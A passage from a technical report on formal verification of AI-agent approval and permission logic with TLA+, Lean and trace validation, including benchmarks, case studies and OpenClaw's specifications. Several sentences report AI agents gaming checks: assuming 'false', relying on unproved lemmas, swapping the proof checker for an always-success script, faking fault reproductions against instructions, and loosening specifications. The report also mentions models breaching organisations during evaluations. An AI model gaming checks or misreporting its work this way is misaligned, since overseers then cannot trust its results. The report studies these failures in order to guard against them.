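*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a specification of MongoDB's distributed transactions. The specification wrongly let one transaction use two routers that read the database as it stood at different times. The model check still passed because its configuration had only one router.

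### How far small checks can be trusted

Engineers accept small bounds because of the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that a small example is enough to show most faults. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives evidence for it from SPIR-V and WGSL, two languages for graphics processors. His group described parts of both languages' official specifications in Alloy and found problems in each, all of which appeared in modest examples. After fixing the problems, they searched well beyond the size at which the last one had appeared and found no more.

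This is encouraging, but Alloy soon struggled with large, intricate graphs, so the extended search could not go very far. It would still have missed any fault that appears only in a very large example. Donaldson accepts that problems may exist in larger examples, and compares the resulting confidence to that gained from testing, but describes the check as more systematic. *Using Alloy to model-check visual design notations* (2008) similarly claims only that a high proportion of errors tends to appear at small sizes.

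The MongoDB fault fits the hypothesis because it can appear with only two routers, but the check missed it because it used only one. The hypothesis concerns the number of objects, and a fault that involves few objects can still take many steps to appear. TLC sets no limit on the length of a behaviour, so it could find DynamoDB's 35-step fault.

Sometimes a check of a small case provably covers every size. In the session specification, no step of one session reads or changes another session's variables, and the invariant concerns one session at a time. Suppose a behaviour with a thousand sessions violated the invariant in session 12. Deleting every step of the other 999 sessions would leave a behaviour of session 12 alone, with the same violation. A check with one session therefore covers any number of sessions. The argument fails when sessions share something. For example, the pairing requests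 share a counter, so a check with one request finds no problem even though two requests can be unsafe.

Researchers call a number c a cutoff if a property that holds for every size up to c must hold for all sizes. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) notes that a cutoff exists for any given system and safety property. If the property fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, 1 is a cutoff, so finding a cutoff can be as hard as determining whether the property holds at every size. The same paper constructs an example in which no process can reach a certain state unless at least 16 are running. An engineer who checked only up to 15 processes would wrongly conclude that the state was unreachable.

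Practical cutoffs exist for some restricted designs. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) recounts results by Emerson and Namjoshi for token rings, where processes in a circle pass a single token around. The cutoff depends on the form of the requirement. But *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) proves that for some families of networks and a broad class of requirements, no algorithm can decide whether a requirement holds at every size. Agents that delegate freely do not form a token ring, so an engineer usually needs an argument about the particular design, like the one for sessions.

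### Invariants that hold because nothing happens

An invariant can also hold because the dangerous action never occurs in the specification. Here is an example in four lines:

```
VARIABLES approved, paid
Init == approved = FALSE /\ paid = FALSE
Pay  == approved /\ paid' = TRUE /\ UNCHANGED approved
Spec == Init /\ [][Pay]_<<approved, paid>>
```

The invariant is `paid => approved`. TLC finds one state and no violation, but the engineer forgot to include a step that grants approval. `Pay` can never happen, so the invariant would hold however badly the rest of the payment code worked. TLC's deadlock check would catch the omission here because no step is possible. In a larger specification, other steps could continue, and the deadlock check would then miss it.

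The most direct remedy is a reachability check, in which the engineer gives TLC an invariant that should fail, here `paid = FALSE`. If TLC finds a violation, the counterexample is an ordinary, successful payment. If it finds none, payment is impossible in the model and the original result is empty. On the full invoice specification, the corresponding invariant `paid = {}` fails after three steps: Output, Approve and Pay.

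TLC can also report coverage, which counts how often it used each part of the specification. A count of zero for `Pay` reveals the problem without anyone thinking of the right question. In the delegation example with two agents, `Delegate` has a nonzero count, but the faulty line of `Limit` has a count of zero.

The remaining remedy is a negative specification, a copy with a deliberate fault that TLC should reject. OpenClaw's published specifications include such copies. The faulty version of `Limit` could serve as one. If TLC accepts it with two agents, two agents are too few to expose that fault.

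These remedies catch different problems. In the middle row below, payment requires both approval and an open session.

| Problem | Reachability check | Coverage | Negative specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step grants approval | Payment is unreachable | `Pay` has a count of zero | TLC rejects a copy of `Pay` without the approval test, so the problem stays hidden |
| No step opens the session | Payment is unreachable | `Pay` has a count of zero | TLC accepts a copy without the approval test, which reveals the problem |
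| Delegation with only two agents | An agent cannot pass on authority it received | The last line of `Limit` has a count of zero | TLC accepts the faulty `Limit`, which reveals the problem |

When TLC rejects a negative specification, the engineer knows that the check can fail and that the invariant and bounds are enough to catch the inserted fault. The engineer should still read the counterexample, because the specification may have failed for some other reason. The result also doesn't show whether the check would catch faults that nobody thought to insert.

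Real bugs make good deliberate faults because they do not depend on the engineer's imagination. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the messaging app. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved the faulty version insecure. This is better evidence than two invented faults, but two is a small number.

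A check can be nearly worthless even after all three remedies have been applied. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a March 2026 newsletter by a TLA+ specialist, examines specifications that a language model wrote for a security project. In one of them, a single step records that the software has detected an attack and sets the decision to "block". The invariant is that if the software has detected an attack, the decision is "block". The step is reachable, and the check would fail if "block" were changed to "allow", but the invariant does little more than repeat the line it checks.

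The newsletter's author sees this in almost every specification written by AI, and says language models rarely propose invariants that could fail because of timing or a combination of distant steps. This is one specialist's impression, not a count. The author also gives a counterexample, in which an expert obtained a much more demanding invariant with a language model's help. The author expected the article to become outdated quickly.

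### Assumptions about the world outside

An engineer writes some assumptions into a specification as `ASSUME` statements, but makes many others by leaving steps out. If the attacker has no step for forging a signature, the engineer has assumed that the cryptography is sound. If no step lets a sandboxed process read the host's files, the engineer has assumed that the sandbox holds.

Models often represent a system's configuration as fixed values. The model checker's configuration file fixed three settings that the MongoDB specification depended on, including the isolation level. Cheng and colleagues wrote these settings into the specification as explicit assumptions, so readers can see that the result does not cover a database with other settings.

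TLC cannot check whether such assumptions hold in the real system. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its language models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A correct specification of the intended environment would not have prevented this.

An engineer can at least find out which results depend on an assumption by adding the step that the assumption rules out and running TLC again. For example, the engineer could add a step in which an attacker copies a session's credential. The invariant `ClosedMeansRevoked` would still hold, because closing the session revokes the credential no matter who has a copy, but an invariant that only the agent ever uses the credential would fail. So the second design goal, unlike revocation at closing, depends on keeping the credential secret.

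### Proof for any number of agents

A machine-checked proof can remove the bounds on a model-checking result. One change, `Limit(a) == level[a]`, repairs the delegation example. With three agents, TLC then finds 15 states and no violation. A short argument extends the result to any number of agents.

At the start no agent has a giver, so `NeverGrows` holds. Suppose it holds and agent a delegates to agent b. The new level of b is at most that of a, which does not change. Any agent that had already received its level from b still has no more than b does, because b's level has only risen. Nothing else changes, so `NeverGrows` still holds. The argument works for any number of agents.

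An invariant that every step preserves in this way is called inductive. Many true invariants, including the earlier rule that no approval pays more than once, are not inductive by themselves. If approval 7 has already paid once but is still in `granted`, the state satisfies the rule, but one more payment would break it. The repaired code never reaches this state because it removes each approval as it is used. TLC therefore never encounters the state, but a proof has to rule it out. To do so, the engineer needs a stronger invariant that also requires any approval still in `granted` to have paid for nothing.

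Finding these stronger invariants is a large part of the work, and language models are now fairly good at it. TLAPS-Bench contains 265 properties to prove, drawn from 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on a harder subset of 70 properties from 12 specifications, which excluded those that AI agents found too easy. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of the 70 (44.3%) at its highest effort setting. A property counted as proved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. All the attempts together cost $329.

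Sol's success rate varied widely between systems. Fifteen of the 31 properties it proved came from one cache protocol, FLASH, and it proved only 16 of the other 55, or 29%. It proved none in either of two specifications of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed systems. GPT-6 Astra proved two properties of ZooKeeper's leadership rules after finding a compact way to describe the support that each leader has. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proof for the same two properties but proved neither.

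The specifications of approval logic in this report are much smaller than those in the benchmark, so proofs about them should be easier, though the benchmark does not test that. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications they collected, although engineers had already checked most of those specifications heavily with model checkers.

### What a proof takes on trust

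Proofs can be empty too. Some agents in TLAPS-Bench tried to cheat. One added an assumption equivalent to "false", from which anything follows. Another relied on a lemma it had not proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues now prevent this by making the specification read-only, tracking which lemmas each proof uses, and checking the result on a clean machine. They still have to trust TLAPS and the solvers it calls, and they had to work around a bug that made TLAPS expand one definition incorrectly.

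As Donaldson points out, a proof checker also cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved. The agents in AlphaProof Code produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checks automatically. But people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that describe the security requirements and how the processor behaves. An error in those lines could undermine the proofs that rest on them.

A fault found in April 2026 was in software that a verified program depended on. Ten AI agents had written and verified the program, lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes setting Claude to attack lean-zip with fuzzers, which test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. In more than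 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found two problems outside it.

The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program can then read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space, which can overwrite other memory. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 had the fault, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

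The other problem was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading ZIP archives. It used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it run out of memory and crash. According to the post, the more remarkable finding is the absence of memory faults in the verified code. That absence is strong evidence that the proofs were worth having.

A dispute over libcrux, a cryptography library from the company Cryspen, concerns the specifications and whether anyone had run the proofs. Cryspen verifies parts of libcrux with F\*, another proof system. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptography, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must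 also trust the compiler, system libraries and F\* itself. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that an older library, HACL\*, had twice turned out to have errors in its specifications.

In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reported three faults in the specifications and proofs of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. One was in the specification of decompression, which should turn a d-bit number x into 3329x/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, the formula has to add 2ᵈ⁻¹ before dividing by 2ᵈ and dropping the remainder. The specification added 1,664, the right constant for compression, so for d = 1 and x = 0 it gave 832 instead of 0. Another specification left out a mathematical transformation during encryption, and a lemma stated that 12-bit numbers fit into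 one bit.

The program decompressed and encrypted correctly, so a completed proof should have exposed the mismatch with the specification. According to Symbolic Software, the build accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs, while Cryspen's documentation listed them as verified. Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its GitHub account and of closing its proposed fixes, then adopting them. Bhargavan's post asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient, but it does not discuss those accusations, and it predates the three findings.

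In a later post, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three more findings in libcrux's code for digital signatures. In March, Cryspen fixed the two that affected the running program. The third was a wrong specification of processor instructions, so some statements that the proofs relied on were false. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in all, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He works at Symbolic Software, so the count comes from one side of the dispute, but the company's post gives file names and line numbers that anyone can check.

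The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Most of the faults were in unverified code, where Bhargavan said users should expect them. But the unchecked modules support Symbolic Software's complaint that Cryspen's use of the word "verified" overstated what it had done. A TLA+ or Alloy specification can mislead people in the same way if nobody runs the check. The security project in the March newsletter had published an Alloy specification with two assertions and instructions to check them, but the file lacked a required line and did not compile.

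## Keeping the specification in step with the code

Even a specification that compiles and has well-chosen invariants and bounds describes the code only at one point in time. Drift is a difference between the two that arises when one changes without the other. It is an old problem. *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation* (2011) describes a team whose design diagrams gradually went out of date because the engineers made their changes in a different model.

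Suppose the invoice agent's code checks for approval in the function behind its payment tool. A few months later, a developer adds a tool that pays several invoices at once:

```
def pay(invoice):
    if invoice not in approved:
        return refuse(invoice)
    bank.send(invoice)

def pay_batch(invoices):        # added later
    for invoice in invoices:
        bank.send(invoice)
```

The new function does not check the approvals. In the specification, `Pay` is still the only action that makes a payment, so TLC still finds 82 states and no violation. Running TLC every night would not help, because it does not read the code. To update the specification, an engineer would have to add the action below to `Next`. `SUBSET Calls` is the set of all groups of invoices that the language model could submit for payment.

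```
PayBatch == /\ \E batch \in SUBSET Calls : paid' = paid \cup batch
            /\ UNCHANGED <<request, approved>>
```

TLC then reports an unapproved payment after one step. The hard part is noticing that the specification needs the new action. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis calls testing that code matches its specification "conformance checking", and there are several ways to do it.

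### Extracting constants from the source

The cheapest remedy is a script that copies facts from the code into the specification. It collects values such as tool names, default settings and allowlists, and writes them into TLC's configuration file. OpenClaw's published specifications use a script of this kind. The specification can then state which values it was written for:

```
CONSTANT ToolsInCode
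ASSUME ToolsInCode = {"pay"}
```

Once `pay_batch` is in the code, the script adds it to `ToolsInCode`. TLC checks assumptions before it starts searching, so it stops with an error, and the engineer learns that the code has a tool the specification lacks.

The script compares names and values but not logic. If a developer deletes the approval test from `pay`, the list of tools stays the same and the check passes. The script would also miss a nightly job that pays overdue invoices, because the job isn't a tool.

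### Trace validation

Trace validation checks whether a recorded run of the code is a behaviour the specification permits. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe a version that uses TLC:

1. The engineer adds a log statement wherever the program completes something that corresponds to a step of the specification, such as sending a message or updating shared data.
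2. The program runs, and each of its processes writes events to a file with timestamps. A script merges the files.
3. The engineer writes a trace specification. It has the same actions as the original, but an action can happen only if it matches the next line of the log.
4. TLC searches for a behaviour that matches the log from the first line to the last.

In the invoice agent's trace version of `Pay` below, `Log` is the list of recorded events and `line` is the number of the next event to match.

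```
TracePay == /\ line <= Len(Log)
            /\ Log[line].event = "Pay"
            /\ Log[line].invoice = request
            /\ Pay
            /\ line' = line + 1
```

Suppose the code logs every payment inside `bank.send`. In one recorded session, the agent pays invoice 118 with the user's approval and then calls `pay_batch` with only invoice 119.

| Line | Event | Invoice | Approved so far | Does the specification permit it? |
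|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output | 118 | none | Yes. The language model can request anything. |
| 2 | Approve | 118 | none | Yes. 118 is the current request. |
| 3 | Pay | 118 | 118 | Yes. |
| 4 | Output | 119 | 118 | Yes. |
| 5 | Pay | 119 | 118 | **No.** `Pay` requires an approval for 119. |

TLC matches the first four lines of the log but not the fifth. It has no counterexample to print, because no behaviour of the specification fits the log, but it can show the longest partial match. The engineer then has to find out why the fifth line failed. Here the code is wrong, but in other cases the specification is too strict or a log statement is in the wrong place.

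Engineers should log an action where it takes effect, not next to the guard. If the log statement for payments were inside `pay`, the batch payment would leave no line in the log, and the other four lines would pass.

The log also needs enough detail. If it recorded only event names, TLC would fill in the invoice numbers itself and could match the five lines to a session in which the agent requested and paid invoice 118 twice. The specification permits such a session, so TLC would accept the log. Cirstea and colleagues warn that incomplete logs can lead to wrong acceptances. Incomplete logs can also make the search much slower. For one 90-line log, TLC needed 91 states when the log was complete. With only event names, the usual breadth-first search did not finish within an hour, and a depth-first search, which can stop at the first match, took about 557,000 states.

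Trace validation also cannot prove that the code always follows the specification, however many runs it accepts, although a single rejected run can disprove it. Let C be everything the code can do, R the recorded runs, and S the behaviours the specification permits. If every log passes and the logs are complete, then R ⊆ S. But TLC's result about the specification carries over to the code only if C ⊆ S, and R is usually a tiny part of C. For example, if one session in a thousand uses `pay_batch` without approval, there is about a 61% chance that 500 recorded sessions will all miss it.

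### Generated tests, replays and proofs

Engineers can also generate tests for the code from the specification. TLC can list the reachable states and the steps between them, and a program can turn each path into a test that makes the same calls on the real code and compares the results. These tests cover sequences that users and hand-written tests seldom produce. But if the specification permits only correct payments, they never attempt an incorrect one. To check a guard, they must also call `pay` in states where the specification forbids it and confirm that the code refuses. No generated test will call `pay_batch`, because the specification has no `PayBatch` action.

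Replaying a counterexample, as Zheng and Zhang did on real SDKs, tests only the path on which TLC found a violation. A specification that passes produces no counterexample to replay.

A much stronger remedy is to prove that the code refines the specification. Code refines a specification if the specification permits everything the code does, translated into the specification's variables (C ⊆ S in the notation above). To prove this, an engineer shows that the code starts in a permitted state and that each of its steps either matches a step of the specification or leaves the specification's variables unchanged. The proof would fail for `pay_batch`, because its call to `bank.send` adds an unapproved invoice to `paid`, which no action in the specification allows.

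A compiler can instead produce the code from the specification. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) mention PGo, which produces Go programs, and IronFleet and Verdi, two research projects that proved implementations correct. They consider such methods better suited to new projects than to their own 63,000 lines of C++. Generated code also does not stop a developer from writing `pay_batch` by hand next to it, so only the generated part should hold the bank credentials.

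| Change to the code | Extracted constants | Trace validation | Generated tests | Refinement proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pay_batch` skips the approval check | Detects the new tool | Detects it if a recorded run makes an unapproved batch payment | Miss it | Fails, revealing the fault |
| A nightly job pays overdue invoices | Miss it | Detects it if a recorded run includes the job | Miss it | Fails, if the proof covers the job |
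| Someone deletes the approval test from `pay` | Miss it | Detects it if a recorded run pays an unapproved invoice | Detect it if they attempt forbidden payments | Fails, revealing the fault |

### Faults found and effort in practice

Cirstea and colleagues applied trace validation to six programs and quickly found runs of each that did not match its specification. Some mismatches were harmless. For example, in a program that detects when a distributed computation has finished, a node could send itself a message, which the specification ruled out. The same program, about 500 lines long, also had a real error that made its nodes keep passing a token around after the computation had finished. Since the repair, thousands of its logs have matched the specification.

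In another of their examples, a coordinator must hear from every participant before it commits a transaction. If the program counts the messages instead of recording who sent them, a participant that resends its message after a timeout counts twice, and the coordinator commits too early. Trace validation detected this error reliably, even with logs that contained only event names. The same error could easily occur in approval code. If an agent needs approval from two managers but only counts approvals, one manager could meet the requirement by pressing the button twice.

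The most detailed industrial account of this work comes from Microsoft. Its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies the Azure Confidential Ledger service, lets customers run applications on cloud machines without having to trust the machines' operators. A leader machine proposes entries to a transaction log, follower machines copy them, and an entry is committed once a majority of the machines have it. The team merges about 16 changes a week, so the specification could easily fall behind the code.

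The specification was already wrong before Howard and colleagues used trace validation. They fixed safety violations that existed only in the specification, while the code had faults that checking the specification could not find. They eventually found six serious faults in the code, all before any of them affected customers.

| Fault | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| During a change of machines, the code counted votes from the old and new groups together instead of requiring a majority in each | 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine |
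| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the specification by hand |
| A follower's refusal could make the leader commit too much | Trace validation showed a difference, and random simulation of the corrected specification found a 34-state counterexample |
| A follower could delete committed entries | Existing tests produced logs that failed trace validation |
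| A follower could acknowledge entries without checking that they matched the leader's | Trace validation, during work on the previous fault |
| A retiring machine could stop responding too early, leaving the others stuck | Simulation, after the team made the specification more realistic |

Tests had been passing even when the fault that deleted entries occurred, because their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares the run with the specification at every logged event, so it does not depend on a programmer putting an assertion in the right place. The second fault shows why the check has to be repeated. The team's first repair passed all the tests and went into the product. Months later, after trace validation had led the team to correct the specification, simulation showed that the repair was also unsafe.

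Adding the log statements took about a day. Getting most of the logs to pass took two engineer-months, partly because the team had to add features to TLC and investigate each mismatch. A second, simpler specification took one engineer-week. The checks now run automatically when someone changes the code.

MongoDB had more mixed results in an earlier study, *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020). The team tried trace validation on the database server's replication protocol and generated tests for Realm Sync, which synchronises data between devices. They judged trace validation impractical for the server, whose specification was highly abstract, but the generated tests were highly successful. According to Howard and colleagues, trace validation did reveal a non-trivial fault in the server work, and the difficulties arose because MongoDB did not let TLC infer missing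 values or combine several small steps into one.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from people with a stake in the method. Markus Kuppe co-wrote both the CCF study and the one by Cirstea and colleagues, which includes CCF among its six programs, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Adoption has since widened somewhat. The widely used key-value store etcd now uses trace validation, and Demirbas describes a newer MongoDB specification that puts the storage layer in its own module so that engineers can automatically test the real storage engine against that module.

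### Specifications written by AI

If a language model could write a correct specification from the code, engineers could replace an outdated one whenever they liked. Results depend heavily on the set-up.

Bisharat and colleagues asked 30 language models to write TLA+ specifications from plain-language descriptions. Their headline figures, 26.6% syntactically correct and 8.6% semantically correct, both come from 25 open-weight models attempting 26 specifications, but with different prompts. The 26.6% is for a prompt with three examples. The 8.6% is for a prompt that also led the model through the parts of a specification, and 24.9% of the attempts with that prompt parsed. The other prompts scored zero on the semantic test mainly because of technical failures, such as TLC failing to find a module.

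"Semantically correct" here means that TLC ran the specification without reporting an error, which does not show that the specification describes the intended system. The language models had one attempt each and could not see the error messages. GPT-5, the best of five proprietary models, produced 26 specifications that parsed, and seven of them passed TLC. The research group AI4FM announced its study in March 2026, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

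SysMoBench, another benchmark, starts from the source code of real systems. It measures whether a specification parses, whether TLC can run it, whether it accepts recorded runs of the code, and whether it satisfies invariants that people have checked. Largely the same researchers built Specula, a system that writes specifications and uses them to find faults. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe how it works:

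1. Coding agents read the code, documentation, issue reports and revision history, and propose invariants, citing evidence for each.
2. They write a TLA+ specification, along with smaller versions for particular scenarios so that TLC can search them in reasonable time.
3. They add log statements to the code, record runs and use trace validation to find mismatches. They then repair the specification or the logging.
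4. TLC searches for violations of the invariants.
5. For each violation, an agent tries to make the real code do the same thing and packages the result as a test.

When repairing the specification in step 3, an agent can make a log pass by loosening the specification until it permits almost anything. For Kudu, a storage system, an agent's repair let a follower always overwrite the end of its log. The recorded runs passed, but the specification now allowed a delayed message to erase committed entries. Trace validation cannot detect this, because it checks only that the specification permits the recorded runs. Specula therefore also checks each repaired specification against the invariants, and this check exposed the bad repair.

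Across 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 faults, 207 of them new. TLC found 200 of the faults, and the agents found the rest while reading and describing the code. The median cost per system was $57, and the median time was 3.7 hours. One fault, in the network operating system SONiC, resembles the session that closes without revoking its credential. SONiC notifies every dependent component when it sets up a group of devices but none when it takes the group down, so they keep relying on a group that no longer exists.

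Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 faults to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Four projects account for 46 of the confirmed faults. At least 118 new faults had not yet been reported to developers.

They also report no false positives, by which they mean that Specula reproduced every reported fault on the real code. The detailed figures cover the 14 systems they checked with the latest version, which reported 136 faults and reproduced them all, though two had no serious visible effect. Reproduction shows that the code can behave as reported. Whether that behaviour is a fault depends on the invariant, which the agents inferred themselves, so the developers' confirmations are stronger evidence.

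Cheng and colleagues also compared Specula with Claude Code on five systems, and tried Specula with weaker language models.

| Set-up | SysMoBench score | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and TLA+ tools | 82% | 3 |
| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

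Specula repeats its repairs until the specification meets much the same standards as the benchmark measures, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The difference in faults found is more informative, and also shows how much depends on the language model. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false faults reached the reproduction stage. The agent recognised 33 of them as false, but for the other six it faked a reproduction by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

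Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the agents describe everything relevant. The invariants may leave out properties the system should have, and a specification may still differ from the code in ways that hide a fault. None of the 48 systems is agent software, so Specula's performance on permission checks and approvals is unknown.

Its source of invariants would be a particular problem there, because about 87% of them cite the code or its comments as evidence. For MongoDB, the agents noticed that the database can be set to report a write as committed before it is on disk, so they replaced the usual durability rule with a weaker one. This was correct because MongoDB's developers had chosen that behaviour. But an agent that reads the command tool's faulty guard might similarly conclude that the company intended the OR.

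Regenerating the specification after every change makes this worse. An agent that reads `pay_batch` could decide that batch payments need no approval, and the new specification would pass. The engineer should therefore let the agents rewrite the steps but keep the security invariants fixed, unless a person decides the policy has changed. Cost is a smaller obstacle. At Specula's median price, regenerating a specification for each of CCF's 16 weekly changes would cost about $900 a week.

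Hillel Wayne's newsletter *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* gives another example of the trivial invariants he criticises. One specification defines an import as allowed if the policy accepts unsigned data or the data is signed. It then checks that signed data may be imported. This follows from the definition, so the check cannot fail. Wayne estimates that 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", so many beginners may be getting checks like this.

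This criticism applies only partly to Specula. Half of the shortest counterexamples had nine steps or more, so many of its invariants were far from trivial. But Wayne and a client also failed to get Claude to write a good liveness property, and only 0.9% of Specula's invariants are liveness properties. Claude Code did poorly without Specula's procedure, which suggests that Wayne is still right about what an ordinary user gets.

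*An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026) describes a smaller example, involving revocation. A developer gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 logs of four runs and some code that uses etcd, but no requirements. The model wrote an invariant that TLC found to be false, because a client that has revoked a lease (a time-limited right) can still receive an earlier message that the lease is alive. This matched a fault someone had already reported, and the run cost about 30 cents. The developer stresses that this is a single case and that a careful person could have seen the problem in the log.

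### Driving the code with arbitrary tool calls

Recorded runs are especially weak evidence about agents, because they contain only the tool calls that one language model made. If users ask for one payment at a time, the agent may never call `pay_batch`. Changing the language model can also change which parts of the code run. A team that recorded only Claude Haiku 4.5's runs, for example, would have missed the fault that Khan found in the order of LangGraph's tool calls.

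The `Output` action in the specification allows any tool call at any time, so tests of the code should do the same. An engineer can easily replace the language model with a small program that returns random tool calls, since the surrounding code only needs text in a certain format. The program should read its list of tools from the code, so that it includes new ones automatically. It should choose arguments mostly from a small pool, such as three invoices, so that requests and approvals often concern the same invoice, and it should sometimes send malformed calls to test the parser. A second program can approve requests, revoke credentials and resend messages at random moments. Trace validation then checks the logs against the specification.

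With two tools to choose from, the chance that ten random calls never include `pay_batch` is 1 in 1,024. Random calls are much less likely to trigger faults that need a particular sequence. If there are 20 possible actions and a fault requires five of them in a fixed order, a random sequence of five has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of triggering it.

Experience with other software is mixed. *Concurrent Development of Model and Implementation* describes using a random "test-bot" to get longer traces, and *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation* reports that MongoDB recorded its server's behaviour while fuzz-testing it. But Howard and colleagues abandoned a prototype that fed generated inputs and faults to CCF, because it produced too few interesting behaviours.

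A generator could do better by using the specification to choose its next call, favouring steps that lead to states no earlier run has reached. Cirstea and colleagues plan to steer programs in this way. The invoice specification has only 82 states, so a generator could visit every state and try the payments that the specification forbids there. Even then, R would be only part of C, since the code has details such as timing and stored data that the specification leaves out.

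Cirstea and colleagues also intend to study whether trace validation can monitor a running program and block any step that the specification does not permit. For an agent, such a monitor would check the tool calls that occur, including ones that no generator produced. It would have to be placed in front of `bank.send`, because inside `pay` it would miss the batch payments, as the log statement did.

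## OpenClaw's published specifications compared with its reported vulnerabilities

OpenClaw's published specifications can be compared with real faults. Its developers have documented TLA+ specifications of its security since January 2026, and researchers filed 470 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) against it in the eleven weeks from the end of that month.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that over 100,000 people starred it on GitHub within weeks. A central process, the gateway, receives messages and sends the agent's commands to the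 machines that run them, which OpenClaw calls nodes.

### What the specifications cover

A developer known as vignesh07 kept the specifications in a separate repository. OpenClaw's page about them, *Formal verification (security models)*, dates from 26 January 2026 and began with five claims.

| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Gateway exposure | If other machines can connect to the gateway without a password or token, an attacker may be able to take it over remotely. A password or token keeps unauthenticated attackers out. |
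| Command execution | A command runs on a node only if it is on the node's allowlist and among its declared commands and, where the owner has switched approvals on, a person has approved it. Nobody can replay an approval, "in the model". |
| Pairing | Pairing requests expire, and there is a limit on how many can be pending. |
| Group messages | In groups where the agent responds only when someone mentions it, an unauthorised control command cannot get round that rule. |
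| Session isolation | Direct messages from different people go to different sessions unless the owner links or configures them otherwise. |

A day later, OpenClaw added claims about simultaneous pairing requests, messages that a platform sends twice, and the order of precedence among routing settings.

For most claims, the page lists both passing runs and runs of negative specifications, the deliberately faulty copies described earlier. The October 2026 version lists 18 passing runs and 17 runs of faulty copies. One faulty copy has the race condition that lets two pairing requests past the limit.

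The project describes the runs as a regression suite, a set of checks that should catch old kinds of fault if they come back, and not as a proof that OpenClaw is secure. It warns that the specifications are separate from the TypeScript code and may come to differ from it, that TLC's results are bounded, and that some claims assume a correct deployment and configuration. The page doesn't give the invariants, the bounds or the number of states, so readers need the repository to judge how demanding the checks were.

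The session-isolation claim shows why the assumption about configuration matters. A statement added to the page on 27 January requires routing to keep direct messages "isolated by default". But according to a security page in the same day's documentation changes (vignesh07, 2026, in *docs*), all direct messages go to one main session by default, so that the assistant remembers a conversation across devices. Owners whose agent talks to several people should consider turning isolation on.

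TLC could have passed a specification whose initial state had isolation switched on, although a new installation has it switched off. By October, OpenClaw had corrected the later claim on its page to say that the default is a single shared session and that strict separation applies only if the owner chooses an isolating setting. The original claim remains in the table without that qualification.

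### The link to the code

The project did try to keep the specifications in step with the code. It built an automatic job that ran whenever a developer proposed a change to OpenClaw, then removed it, by 17 March 2026 at the latest. The job's full text survives in the change that deleted it, OpenClaw's *CI* (CI stands for continuous integration, the automatic checks on each proposed change). The job worked like this:

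1. It fetched the proposed code and the latest specifications.
2. A script extracted the tool groups from the code. These are named sets of tools that an owner can allow or deny together.
3. The job compared the extracted groups with the copies stored alongside the specifications, and counted any difference as drift.
4. TLC ran 51 targets that should pass.
5. TLC ran just over 50 faulty copies that it should reject.
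6. If there was drift, the job posted a comment on the proposed change, with a note that the check was for information and did not block anything.

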